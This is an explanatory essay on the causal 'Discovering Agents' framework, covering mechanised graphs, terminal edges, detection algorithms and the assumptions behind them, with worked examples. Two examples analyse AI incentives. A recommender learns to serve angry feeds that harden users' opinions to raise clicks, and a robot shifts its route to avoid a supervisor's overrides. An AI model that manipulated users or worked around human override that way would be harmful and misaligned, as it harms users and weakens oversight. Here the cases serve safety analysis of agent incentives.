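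The two kinds of intervention differ in what the agents know, not in when they move. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with repeated trials. For a mechanism intervention, the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese on every trial, and the mouse learns from earlier trials. For an object-level intervention, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning, then changes something on one trial only. Measuring a rule takes many trials after learning has settled and, strictly speaking, infinitely many.

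Dawid treated a soft intervention on a variable as the same as setting its parameter node. Hammond and colleagues accept this for a single agent whose decision rules do not depend on one another in a cycle. With several agents, the two operations can have very different effects, because other agents may respond to a new rule.

Counterfactual questions about rules also require choosing which of the actual rules to keep. Suppose Ann and Ben always picked heads, and we ask what Ben would have earned if Ann's machine had paid two coins per match. Hammond and colleagues' default method recalculates every rule, so it allows all three equilibria and gives 1 or 0.5 as the answer, even though the extra coin would give neither player a reason to stop picking heads. They also describe a method that keeps as many of the actual rules as possible, but it is more complicated and they do not use it in their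 main examples.

### The principle of independent mechanisms

Links between rules conflict with the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, a common assumption in causal machine learning. The principle, as Kenton and colleagues state it, is that changing one variable's mechanism does not change any other variable's mechanism, and that knowing one mechanism gives no knowledge of any other. In the standard example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physical law that makes high places colder is the same everywhere, and nobody could work out that law from a list of altitudes alone.

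An agent's decision rule violates both parts. If someone rewires Ben's machine to pay when the picks differ, and Ben can see Ann's pick, he stops copying her and picks the opposite. The change to the mechanism of U_B has changed the mechanism of B. An observer who knows that Ben wants coins, and sees only that he has stopped copying Ann, can also infer that someone has probably altered his machine.

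Of the three examples on the icy floor, only the clockwork toy satisfies the principle. The cheese-loving mouse's rule depends on the mechanisms of both X and U, and the rule of the mouse that likes the right-hand square depends on the mechanism of X.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods based on the principle are unreliable where agents helped to produce the data, as in sociology or in records of reinforcement learning agents during training. They also treat the violation as evidence that an agent is present. But a link into a rule is not enough to identify the agent's goal, since the mouse that wants cheese also responds to the ice. Their discovery algorithms therefore identify *terminal edges*, the links that mark a variable an agent cares about for its own sake rather than as a means to something else.

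## The 2022 algorithms for discovering agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm fits the definition because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe does not fit, because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

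The definition starts from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to act: it chooses an action because it expects a result it wants. An experimenter can't see this expectation, but can change the results of the actions and check whether the policy changes too. Decision theorists also treat agents as choosing policies for their results, but they begin by stating who the agents are and what those agents want, while an experimenter using the causal definition can try to find out both.

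Kenton and colleagues note that their definition also matches Garrabrant's idea of the future affecting the past. In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, the mouse's choice of direction comes first and affects whether it gets the cheese, but its rule for choosing depends on the odds of finding cheese on each side, which it learns from earlier trials.

Whether a system adapts can depend on what one counts as part of it. The thermostat does not adapt to an altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues do not class it as an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its *creation process* (the design, training or selection that gave it its present rule) does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A trained policy is usually frozen and will not adapt, but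 training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so they class the training process as an agent but generally not the policy alone. They admit that this may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

Ryan Carey, who had worked on the earlier influence diagrams, raised this point on the AI Alignment Forum, where Kenton and colleagues had posted a summary, and asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it resembles the thermostat. He contrasted these cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The paper does not define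 proper agents, and Everitt called his thoughts on them half-developed. An experimenter therefore must say in advance whether redesign, retraining or evolution counts as adaptation.

### A model without labels

The algorithms work on a *mechanised structural causal model*. Like the mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues, it pairs each object-level variable V with exactly one mechanism variable, M_V, and allows cycles among the mechanism variables but not among the object-level variables. For the mouse, M_D is its decision rule, M_X describes the ice and M_U describes where the cheese tends to be.

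Unlike a mechanised game, the model has no labels for decisions or utilities, because the algorithms have to find them. A link can also run into any mechanism, not only a decision rule, but no arrow runs from an event to a mechanism.

Kenton and colleagues also assume that the model's equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. The matching game with simultaneous picks has three equilibria, so it satisfies this assumption only if something selects one of them. This is less of a problem when testing one rule, because the experimenter fixes all the others.

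Carey objected that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into events and mechanisms, but a physical system does not come divided. Everitt agreed that the method depends on the division and pointed to an appendix that derives one from repeated play. The example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and receives a payout. The derivation has three steps:

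1. Draw two rounds. The program's rule in round two depends on the arm it picked and the payout it received in round one, and that payout depended on the odds in round one.
2. Remove the events of round one from the graph. A direct link now runs from the odds in round one to the rule in round two.
3. Merge the two rounds' odds into one variable and the two rounds' rules into another. To change a merged variable, the experimenter changes it in both rounds. To measure it, the experimenter looks at round two.

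The result is a link from the odds to the rule, as in the mouse's graph. The derivation works because the program plays more than once and learns between rounds, so it doesn't work for a system that acts only once.

### Terminal edges

The cheese-loving mouse responds to the ice only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. Other links between mechanisms may have nothing to do with agency. Suppose the cheese reaches the floor through a hatch, along with warm air that makes the ice less slippery. The more often the experimenter supplies cheese, the less often the mouse slips, so M_X responds to M_U even though the ice is not an agent.

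To sort these links, Kenton and colleagues use a *structural mechanism intervention*, which changes a variable's rule so that the variable ignores its object-level causes. In symbols, setting the mechanism of V to m is structural if

P(V | direct causes of V, do(M_V = m)) = P(V | do(M_V = m))

V may still vary at random, but its causes no longer affect it. A structural intervention on X could use a moving floor to carry the mouse to a random square, whichever way it sets off. A structural intervention on U could involve feeding the mouse cheese on half of all trials, wherever it ends up. In both cases the rule itself changes, so the mouse can learn about the change and adapt.

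A link from M_W to M_V is a *terminal edge* if it passes two tests:

1. V's rule can still respond to changes in M_W when every variable that W directly affects ignores W.
2. V's rule stops responding to changes in M_W when every variable that V directly affects ignores V.

Passing the first test shows that W matters for its own sake, since W no longer affects anything else. Passing the second shows that V's rule responds because of V's effects. The link from the ice to the mouse's rule fails the first test. The link from the hatch to the ice fails the second, because warm air softens the ice even when the mouse gets cheese regardless of its position.

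### Algorithm 1: from experiments to a graph

Algorithm 1 turns experimental results into a mechanised causal graph with its terminal edges marked. It relies on a procedure called leave-one-out. To find out whether W directly affects V, the experimenter fixes every variable except V, changes W alone, and checks whether V responds. If Y stands for all the variables other than V and W, there is an arrow from W to V when, for some setting y and some pair of values w and w′,

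P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′))

Fixing the other variables rules out indirect effects. Changing the mouse's direction normally changes its chance of getting the cheese, but not if the experimenter has put the mouse on a particular square, so there is no arrow from D to U. The proof that leave-one-out finds the correct graph follows directly from the definition of an arrow in a causal graph, which is that one variable affects another when all the others are held fixed.

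The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Apply leave-one-out to all the variables, events and mechanisms alike.
2. Check that the result is a mechanised model. Stop if any object-level variable has no mechanism or more than one, or if an arrow runs from an event to a mechanism.
3. For each link from M_W to M_V, make W's direct effects ignore W, fix the other mechanisms, and vary M_W. If M_V responds in at least one setting, mark the link as terminal.
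4. For each marked link, make V's direct effects ignore V and vary M_W again. If M_V responds in even one setting, remove the mark.

The mouse's choice depends on how much better its chance of cheese is if it goes right. That difference, which is 0.40 in the original set-up, is a product of two factors:

(a_R − a_L) × (c_R − c_L)

Here a_R and a_L are the chances of ending up on the right-hand square after choosing right and after choosing left, and c_R and c_L are the chances of getting cheese on the right-hand and left-hand squares. A structural intervention on X makes the first factor zero, and one on U makes the second zero. The table shows the four relevant experiments.

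| Change | Everything else | Advantage of going right | Mouse's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese moves from mostly right to mostly left | Original ice | 0.40, then −0.40 | changes |
| Floor goes from preserving most moves to reversing them | Original cheese | 0.40, then −0.40 | changes |
| Floor goes from preserving most moves to reversing them | Mouse gets cheese on half of all trials, wherever it is | 0, then 0 | stays the same |
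| Cheese moves from mostly right to mostly left | Floor carries the mouse to a random square | 0, then 0 | stays the same |

The first two rows show that M_U and M_X both have links to M_D. The third shows that the mouse stops responding to the ice once its position has no bearing on the cheese. Its position is therefore only a means to the cheese, and the link from M_X is not terminal. The link from M_U passes the first test because U has no effects to cut off, and the last row shows that it passes the second, so it is the only terminal link. No links run from the mouse's rule to the other mechanisms, since training the mouse always to go left changes neither the ice nor the odds of finding cheese on each side.

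### Algorithm 2: from the graph to agents

Algorithm 2 converts the marked graph into a game graph. For every terminal edge from M_W to M_V, it labels V a decision and W a utility. All remaining variables are chance variables. It then gives the same colour to decisions and utilities whose mechanisms are connected by a path of terminal edges, regardless of the edges' direction. Each colour stands for one agent, so if terminal edges run from one utility's mechanism to the mechanisms of two decisions, both decisions belong to the same agent.

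For the cheese-loving mouse, D becomes a decision, U its utility and X a chance variable. These labels give the game graph that Kenton and colleagues started with.

The mouse that likes the right-hand square gets a different graph. Moving the cheese doesn't change the mouse's rule, so there is no link from M_U. The rule still responds to the ice when the cheese has nothing to do with position, so the link from M_X passes the first test. The second test requires that X not depend on D, so the experimenter compares two floors on which the mouse's direction doesn't affect where it ends up, such as one that always carries it left and one that always carries it right. The mouse prefers the second floor, but its direction makes no difference on either, so its rule stays the same. The link is therefore terminal, which makes X the utility and U a chance variable.

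The clockwork toy doesn't respond to anything, so its graph has no links between mechanisms and therefore no agents. The three creatures produce identical records on the original floor, but the two algorithms give each creature a correct graph that differs from those of the other two.

A terminal edge shows which variable an agent cares about, but not whether the agent wants more or less of it. A mouse that avoided cheese would have the same mechanised graph as one that sought it. To tell them apart, the modeller has to look at which way each mouse goes.

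Jørgensen and colleagues point out that, without further restrictions, one can describe any variable as an agent that plays a best response. For example, a clockwork toy that always runs right behaves optimally if its utility is constant, because every outcome is then equally good. This description leads to no false or informative predictions. The 2022 algorithms avoid such descriptions because they count a variable as a decision only if its rule changes in some experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore read the 2022 paper as a set of assumptions under which one can identify the agents that play best responses and the variables that enter their utilities.

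### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from every other agent's. Two of them count as connected if a path of arrows runs from the decision to the utility without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Every group must contain at least one decision and one utility.
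2. Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms. In other words, they play a subgame perfect equilibrium.
3. Agents break ties consistently. If several rules are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes.

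The first assumption is needed mainly for the colours. If one agent made two unrelated decisions for unrelated goals, no experiment could distinguish it from two agents, so Kenton and colleagues assume that only separate agents reason about their decisions independently. They consider this the most restrictive of the five assumptions, and they give examples where it fails and the algorithms produce the wrong graph.

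The second ensures that agents learn about a change to the rules and respond whenever responding benefits them. The third ensures that they do not respond when responding makes no difference to them. In the last two rows of the table above, the mouse is indifferent between left and right. If it happened to switch sides as the cheese moved, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it was not adapting for the sake of the cheese.

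The fourth is a weak version of the principle of independent mechanisms. It allows physical links, such as the one from the hatch to the ice, but rules out any that pass both terminal-edge tests. The fifth lets the experimenter set up the revealing cases. This is a strong requirement outside a simulation, because someone would have to make the floor reverse every move and ensure that the mouse knew.

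Theorem 1 states that if a system satisfies all five assumptions, applying Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 gives its true game graph. The proof goes through the graph part by part.

Leave-one-out finds arrows between events directly. Arrows into a decision need more care, because an agent may ignore something it can see. If the mouse can see the cheese but always goes right, the experimenter can't tell from its behaviour what it sees. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can impose a rule that uses the information, such as "go toward the cheese", and leave-one-out then finds the arrow.

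*Decisions.* By the first assumption, a path runs from any decision D to one of the agent's utilities U without passing through another of its utilities. The experimenter sets each variable on the path equal to the one before it and stops D from affecting anything else. In the mouse example, the floor is not slippery and the cheese is always on the right. The agent picks the action that makes U equal 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step, so that the cheese is always on the left, and the agent has to change its rule to keep U at 1. It does this even when U affects nothing else, so the link passes the first terminal-edge test. If D no longer affects any other variable, all rules are equally good and the agent has no reason to switch, so the link also passes the second test.

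The argument above shows that every utility has a terminal edge leaving its mechanism. Suppose W is not a utility. If we remove W's effects on other variables and fix every mechanism except W's own and the agent's rule, changing W's mechanism cannot affect the agent's expected utility. The agent therefore does not respond, and the edge from W's mechanism to the agent's rule is not terminal. This is why the ice and the mouse's position do not count as goals of the cheese-loving mouse.

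*Colours.* The terminal edges connect each agent's decisions only to its own utilities. By the first assumption, each connected group corresponds to exactly one agent.

The theorem's guarantee that the algorithms never mistake anything else for a decision follows almost entirely from the fourth assumption, that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. Algorithm 2 uses these same edges to identify decisions. The proof therefore offers no argument against someone who thinks that a mechanical process could pass both tests. Kenton and colleagues can reply that passing the tests is what they mean by making a decision, since they offer the method as a definition of agents as well as a way of finding them. But the theorem then gives no independent evidence that the definition is right.

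Under weaker conditions, Algorithm 2 still finds every decision but may also produce false positives. The model must include something the agent values, or a variable on the causal path to it, that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that change. The agent need not be perfectly rational, and the experimenter need not be able to impose every possible function. A thermostat could be a false positive if its designers replaced it during the experiment and the model left them out, because the thermostat's rule would appear to adapt when the designers had made the choice.

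The weaker list still seems to need something like the third assumption. Suppose a mouse reliably pursues cheese but chooses its direction arbitrarily when that direction doesn't affect where it ends up. If these arbitrary choices happen to vary with the cheese's location, step 4 of Algorithm 1 removes the mark from the mouse's only terminal edge, and Algorithm 2 then classifies its direction as a chance variable. The algorithms would miss a real decision even though the mouse meets every condition on the list.

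### Algorithm 3: translating back

Algorithm 3 converts a game graph into the corresponding mechanised causal graph. It gives each variable V a mechanism M_V. For each decision D and each other variable V, it draws a link from M_V to M_D if V is s-reachable from D. S-reachability is Koller and Milch's graphical test for whether V's rule matters to the agent choosing at D. The algorithm marks the link as terminal if V is one of that agent's utilities and a path of arrows runs from D to V without passing through another of that agent's utilities. In the mouse's game graph, X and U are both s-reachable from D and only U is a utility, so the algorithm produces the same mechanised graph as the experiments did.

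Under the five assumptions, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph with Algorithm 3, and then back with Algorithm 2, returns the original game graph (Theorem 2). This lets a modeller test a game graph before trusting it. Someone who believes that the clockwork toy wants cheese can draw the game graph, apply Algorithm 3, and read off the prediction that the toy's rule will respond when the cheese moves. An experiment would then show that the rule does not respond, which would refute the game graph.

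Theorem 3 covers the opposite round trip, from a mechanised graph to a game graph and back. It needs two further conditions, because a mechanised graph can contain more information than a game graph. First, the mechanised graph must be one that Algorithm 1 would produce from a game satisfying the five assumptions. Second, any mechanism with an incoming link must also have an incoming terminal edge. The example with the hatch violates the second condition. The ice responds to the supply of cheese, but X is a chance variable, and a game graph cannot show that a chance variable's mechanism depends on another mechanism. Algorithm 2 drops the link, and Algorithm 3 cannot restore it. When both conditions hold, the two graphs are equivalent descriptions of one system. Kenton and colleagues call them a physical and a decision-theoretic representation.

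Theorem 3 seems to fail in one unusual case. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, D₁ and D₂, and wants the sum of U₁ and U₂ to be high. D₁ directly affects only U₁, D₂ affects both utilities, and U₁ also affects U₂. Every path from D₁ to U₂ passes through U₁, so Algorithm 3 does not mark the link from U₂'s mechanism to D₁'s rule as terminal. Algorithm 1 does mark it, as a pair of settings shows:

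- Let U₁ equal D₁, which is 0 or 1, and let U₂ be 10 when U₁ is 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses D₁ = 1 and gets 11.
- Now let U₂ be 10 when U₁ is 0 and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses D₁ = 0 and gets 10, because D₁ = 1 would give it only 1.

The agent's rule responds to U₂'s mechanism, U₂ has no effects to cut off, and the response disappears if U₁ does not depend on D₁. The link therefore passes both tests and loses its terminal mark in the round trip. The consequences are small because every variable still gets the right label and colour.

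### The cost of the experiments

A reader of the forum post asked how much computation the method would need. Kenton replied that he had not considered this in great detail, but thought the runtime of the causal discovery would be O(N²) for N variables, meaning that it grows with the square of N. The number of pairs to test also grows at this rate. The mouse's model has three events and three mechanisms, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs.

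But the procedure as written involves much more work for each pair, because the experimenter has to check for a response under every possible setting of the other N − 2 variables. If each variable has k possible values, there are k^(N−2) such settings, so the work grows exponentially with N. A model with ten events and ten mechanisms has 380 ordered pairs. Even if every variable had only two values, each pair would have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings, or about 100 million comparisons in all. The search can stop at the first response, so finding an arrow may be quick, but establishing that there is no arrow requires checking every setting.

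Mechanisms usually have far more than two values. A yes-or-no decision based on five yes-or-no observations has 2³² deterministic rules, or about 4.3 billion, without counting rules that involve randomness. Whenever the experimenter changes a mechanism, any agent needs time to learn about the change before anyone can measure the agent's new rule. The comparison also requires the experimenter to know whether two distributions are exactly equal, which no finite amount of data can show.

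Kenton and colleagues note in a footnote that leave-one-out may not be the most efficient procedure, and refer to faster ones. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show how many fewer experiments are needed when an experimenter can randomise many variables at once. Randomising one variable of a pair and not the other shows whether the first directly affects the second. Randomising neither shows whether there is an arrow between them, and randomising both shows nothing about the pair. The experimenter can therefore randomise half of the variables, then half of each half, and so on, until every pair has had one variable randomised without the other, and then observe the system without randomising anything. For N variables, this takes log₂(N) + 1 experiments, compared with N − 1 when each experiment randomises at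 most one variable. With eight variables, that is four instead of seven.

The saving depends on assumptions that suit events better than rules. Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no feedback, and an experimenter who knows exactly which variables are independent in each experiment. Kenton and colleagues require the arrows between events to be free of cycles, so a method of this kind could find that part of the graph. The mechanisms may form cycles, as Ann's and Ben's rules do when they pick at the same time, and the footnote suggests an algorithm designed for cyclic models in that case. It adds that faster methods usually require stronger assumptions. Randomising a rule also takes longer than randomising an event, because the agents have to relearn each time, so the number of experiments understates the work.

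Kenton also suggested on the forum that variables could be merged until there are few enough to handle. He expected that merging would not usually change whether the method finds any agency, but could change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions or utilities. He said he had no results on this.

Everitt wrote that the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". When a reader objected that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems, he conceded, in the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' post, that he had put his point too strongly. He said it did matter that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this gives the concept of an agent a definite meaning. But he did not claim to have an algorithm that could list all the agents in an environment,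 and thought such an algorithm impossible for now.

The published claims also became more cautious. The 2022 abstract describes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. In the abstract of the journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) claim only to discover "the presence of agents", given a set of variables and under certain assumptions. The worked examples in the 2022 paper are thought experiments, so they require no real experiments. Kenton and colleagues take a system whose design they know and work out how each of its rules would respond if the others changed.

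## What the algorithms said about known systems, and where they failed

Kenton and colleagues applied their algorithms to systems whose design they already knew, so they could tell whether the resulting graph was correct. Two cases, an actor-critic learner and a content recommender, exposed mistakes in earlier ways of modelling such systems. In two others, the algorithms produced the wrong graph.

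### The actor and the critic

The actor-critic learner is the system that led Christiano to question incentive analysis. Kenton and colleagues model one round of it with six variables:

- A is the action that the actor takes.
- Q is the critic's list of predicted rewards, one for each action.
- S is the state of the world that results from the action.
- R is the reward, which depends on S.
- Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, Q(A).
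- W is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

The actor's objective is to make Y high, and the critic's is to make W high. The critic influences the actor through a link between their rules, because the actor learns over many rounds which actions the critic rates highly.

Suppose the first of two actions earns a reward of 3 and the second earns 5. To test the critic, the experimenter makes the actor take each action half of the time. The critic's best list of predicted rewards is then (3, 5). If the experimenter swaps the outcomes of the two actions, the best list becomes (5, 3), so there is a link from M_S to M_Q. To test the actor, the experimenter fixes the critic's list at (3, 5). The actor maximises only the critic's prediction, which the swap no longer changes, so it takes the second action both before and after the swap. This means there is no link from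 M_S to M_A. When the critic is free to learn, the swap does change the actor's action, but only by changing the critic's list.

The terminal edges show what each component optimises. If Y became −Q(A), the actor would pick the action with the lowest prediction. If W were highest when the prediction exceeded the reward by 1, the critic would change its predictions to (4, 6). Both responses pass the two terminal-edge tests and no others do, so the algorithms identify two agents: an actor with decision A and utility Y, and a critic with decision Q and utility W.

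This result corrects the one-agent diagram that Christiano described, in which A was a chance variable, but it does not explain why the whole system tries to influence the state S and the reward R. Even in the correct graph, S and R do not lie between A and Y or between Q and W, so neither agent, considered alone, has an incentive to control them. Kenton and colleagues respond that the usual incentive concept applies only to single agents, and that a multi-agent version should capture the influence that the actor and critic exert jointly.

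They get the intuitive answer from a coarser graph, in which a single agent chooses A to influence S and, through S, R. They call this graph accurate but less detailed. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that they gave no argument for this claim. Jørgensen and colleagues supply one, based on a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one.

Using the coarser graph needs justification because the two graphs can lead to different predictions. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 3 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the actor always takes the first. The actor is doing the best it can given those predictions, and the critic is right about the only action it sees. Neither has a reason to change, although a single agent pursuing reward would take the second action and get 5. The coarser graph therefore fits only if the critic learns about actions the actor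 would otherwise avoid, for example through occasional random actions.

A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' post worked from a textbook version of the algorithm and preferred a single-agent model. In that model, the critic's estimates are part of the rule that determines A and don't need their own decision variable.

### A recommender trained on a model of its user

A system rewarded for clicks might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to serve with content they will click on. *Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinion. Kenton and colleagues examine this proposal. H₁ is the user's original opinion, M is the system's model of it, D is the content the system recommends, H₂ is the user's opinion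 after seeing the content, and U is the predicted number of clicks. U depends on M and D but not on H₂, so the game graph implies that the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinion. Everitt, Carey and colleagues judged the design safe for this reason.

The mechanised graph may contain a link that the game graph omits. Developers commonly build click predictors from records of past users. If users had reacted differently to the content, the records would have been different, and so would the predictor. The mechanised graph then has a link from M_H₂, the rule for how opinions change, to M_U, the rule for predicting clicks, and another from M_U to the system's policy.

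Suppose the system chooses between a calm feed and an angry one. Users click on half of the posts in a calm feed. An angry feed hardens the opinions of 60% of its users, who then click on 90% of posts, while the rest click on 20%. The average click rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so a predictor fitted to these records predicts more clicks for the angry feed, and the system chooses it. If the angry feed hardened the opinions of only 20% of users, the average would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, and the system would choose the calm feed. Its policy depends on how easily the content changes users' opinions, even though H₂ does not affect U in the game graph.

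This link disappears if the developers obtain the predictions in another way, such as by estimating how often users would click if their opinions stayed the same. The angry feed would then score 0.20 however persuasive it was, and the system would always choose the calm one. Kenton and colleagues think a different procedure of this general kind was probably intended in the 2021 paper. The same game graph fits both designs, so we cannot tell from the graph which one is safe.

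They conclude that incentive analysis based on game graphs is reliable only when no links run into the mechanisms of chance and utility variables. Theorem 3, on converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back, needs a very similar condition. They also describe the recommender as influencing its users in a goal-directed way, because its policy adapts to how its content influences them. But the policy adapts only if someone refits the predictor. If users became harder to persuade and nobody refitted the predictor, the recommendations would stay the same. The evidence of goal-directed influence therefore concerns the recommender together with the process that trains it.

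The same forum reader objected that the graph draws M as an object-level variable, when M is a learned summary of the user and belongs among the mechanisms. The reader also argued that a mechanism is imagined by the modeller if nobody can change it and it is visible only through its effects. Kenton and colleagues agree that a modeller must know how to measure and change every mechanism. This is difficult for M_H₂ because no experimenter can reset how a population forms its opinions, so the argument about the recommender relies on a thought experiment.

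### A learner that a human can override

Langlois and Everitt studied reinforcement learning agents whose actions a human can replace. Kenton and colleagues model two steps of such a system. At each step, the agent makes a decision D, but the action that takes place, X, may be the human's choice instead. The decisive link runs from M_X, the rule for overriding the agent, to the agent's decision rule.

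Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for taking a short route, 0 if a supervisor stops it on the way, and 6 for taking a long route, where the supervisor never interferes. If the supervisor stops it on the short route 20% of the time, that route has an expected reward of 8 and the robot should take it. If the supervisor stops it half of the time, the expected reward is only 5 and the robot should switch to the long route. The robot can make this change without knowing whether the supervisor will stop it on a particular trip.

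The diagram in the earlier paper drew the agent's policy as if it were a decision, with an arrow to it from the override. A reader could easily conclude that the agent sees, before choosing, whether a human has overridden it. Kenton and colleagues treat the policy as a mechanism, which makes clear that the agent knows only the rule for overrides. The algorithms find terminal edges from the same utility to both decision rules, so they correctly assign both decisions to one agent.

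The algorithms can also find that a system contains no agents. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. Changing one mechanism has no effect on the others, so the algorithms label no decisions or utilities and return an ordinary causal graph.

### Systems that no longer adapt

A thermostat and a trained policy with frozen weights pass the causal test only when their creation processes are included, and Kenton and colleagues think a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include those processes. The word "frozen" is ambiguous, because a policy with fixed weights can still respond to its observations. The table shows the chance that each of three frozen policies gets the cheese on the icy floor, assuming that all three were trained on the original set-up.

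| Frozen policy | Original set-up | Cheese mostly on the left | Floor reverses most moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sees the cheese and goes toward it | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Language model that sees the cheese and reads a notice about the floor | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the 2022 definition, the policy that goes toward the cheese is not an agent, although the training that produced it may be. The policy looks like an agent when the cheese moves because it changes direction, but it is still following the same rule, "go toward the cheese". When the floor changes the consequences of its moves, it keeps following that rule and usually ends up on the wrong side.

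The language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed, but when given a notice that the floor now reverses most moves, it heads away from the cheese. One modeller could treat the notice as an observation made before the decision. The decision rule is then a fixed function from notices and cheese positions to moves, and the language model fails the test, as the other two policies do. Another modeller could treat reading the notice as part of the process that sets the rule for the following trials. The rule then changes when the consequences change, and the model passes. Both descriptions fit everything the model does, so no further experiment on the floor would settle which to use.

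*Discovering Agents* says only that a learned policy is not an agent "in general", which leaves room for exceptions. In a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues take a more generous view of language models. They use Dennett's classification of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They think language models probably belong to the last and most advanced group, because the models learn a great deal from humans during training and can be taught some things in a prompt.

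Carey asked on the forum whether an ant that fights is acting on a desire to save its queen, and how accurate its beliefs about the battle would have to be for it to count as doing so. Everitt replied that the ant, like the spinal reflex, inherits its agency from evolution and is probably not quite a proper agent. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition brings some conceptual clarity but mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

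### How a missing variable moves the labels

A variable's classification also depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint B, a factory uses it to make a thermometer T, and C records whether the thermometer's readings are correct, giving the graph B → T → C. Three modellers choose different variables and get different labels for the same system.

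| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

With all three variables in the model, the blueprint changes if the factory reads blueprints by a different convention or if people start measuring temperature on a different scale. The labels match the ordinary description, in which a designer chooses a blueprint to get correct readings.

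If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, a change of temperature scale still leads to a different thermometer. The algorithms therefore label the thermometer a decision, even though it chooses nothing. The results are consistent because M_T stands for different things in the two models. It is the way the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer when the model includes the blueprint, but otherwise it covers everything that determines which thermometer gets made, including the designer's choice. Kenton and colleagues find the label reasonable, since someone did decide to produce that kind of thermometer.

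In general, if a modeller leaves out a decision, the algorithms label the variables it directly affects as decisions. If the modeller leaves out a utility, they label its direct causes as utilities. A "decision" label therefore means that something adapted for the sake of the consequences, but the choice may have happened in a part of the system that the model leaves out.

MacDermott and colleagues give an example in which agency disappears from a model. Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may still have it in a model that includes his walks around the garden.

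The algorithms require someone to choose the variables first. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing things an agent might use to influence the world, such as the content a recommender selects, and things that matter in themselves, such as its users' preferences. This advice helps when the modeller already knows roughly where the agents are, but some readers have objected that it offers little help with raw physical data. Suppose a model of a simulated world has one variable for each location, recording what is there. An agent walking across this world passes through many locations, and none of their variables corresponds to its decision. The modeller would have to construct a variable such as "the direction the walker takes", which requires already having identified the walker.

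### An agent that disappears

The algorithms can miss an agent if its decisions do not directly affect what it cares about. Kenton and colleagues describe a two-player game where this matters. In a simple version, Ann sets a switch to left or right, and Ben, who cannot see the switch, pulls a left or right lever. Ben earns a coin if his lever matches the switch. Ann earns a coin whenever Ben pulls the left lever, regardless of how she set the switch.

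The switch A affects only Ben's utility, U_B. The lever B affects both U_B and Ann's utility, U_A. No path of arrows leads from A to U_A, so the game violates the first assumption behind Theorem 1, which requires each agent's decisions and utilities to form a connected group.

Ann can still influence her earnings over many rounds, because Ben learns to pull the lever on the side where she usually sets the switch. She earns a coin every round if he pulls the left lever and nothing if he pulls the right. Her rule for setting the switch is therefore worth up to a coin per round, even though changing the switch in a single round would make no difference to her.

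Algorithm 1 fixes Ben's rule while it tests Ann's. Ann's earnings then don't depend on what she does, so all her rules are equally good, and she keeps the one that comes first in her order of preference. If the experimenter starts paying her when Ben pulls the right lever instead, she is still indifferent and her rule stays the same. Algorithm 1 therefore finds no terminal edge into M_A, and Algorithm 2 labels both A and U_A as chance variables. Ben is the only agent left in the graph, because his lever affects his own earnings. If it affected only Ann's, Algorithm 2 would not identify him as an agent either.

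Kenton and colleagues consider the mechanised graph accurate and only the game graph wrong. The mechanised graph shows how Ann's rule can affect her earnings, because M_A influences M_B, which determines B, which determines U_A. But Ann can't use this route under the second and third assumptions, which require her to choose the best response to Ben's existing rule and break ties in a fixed order. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to influence their utility through their own rule, and how Algorithm 2 could account for them.

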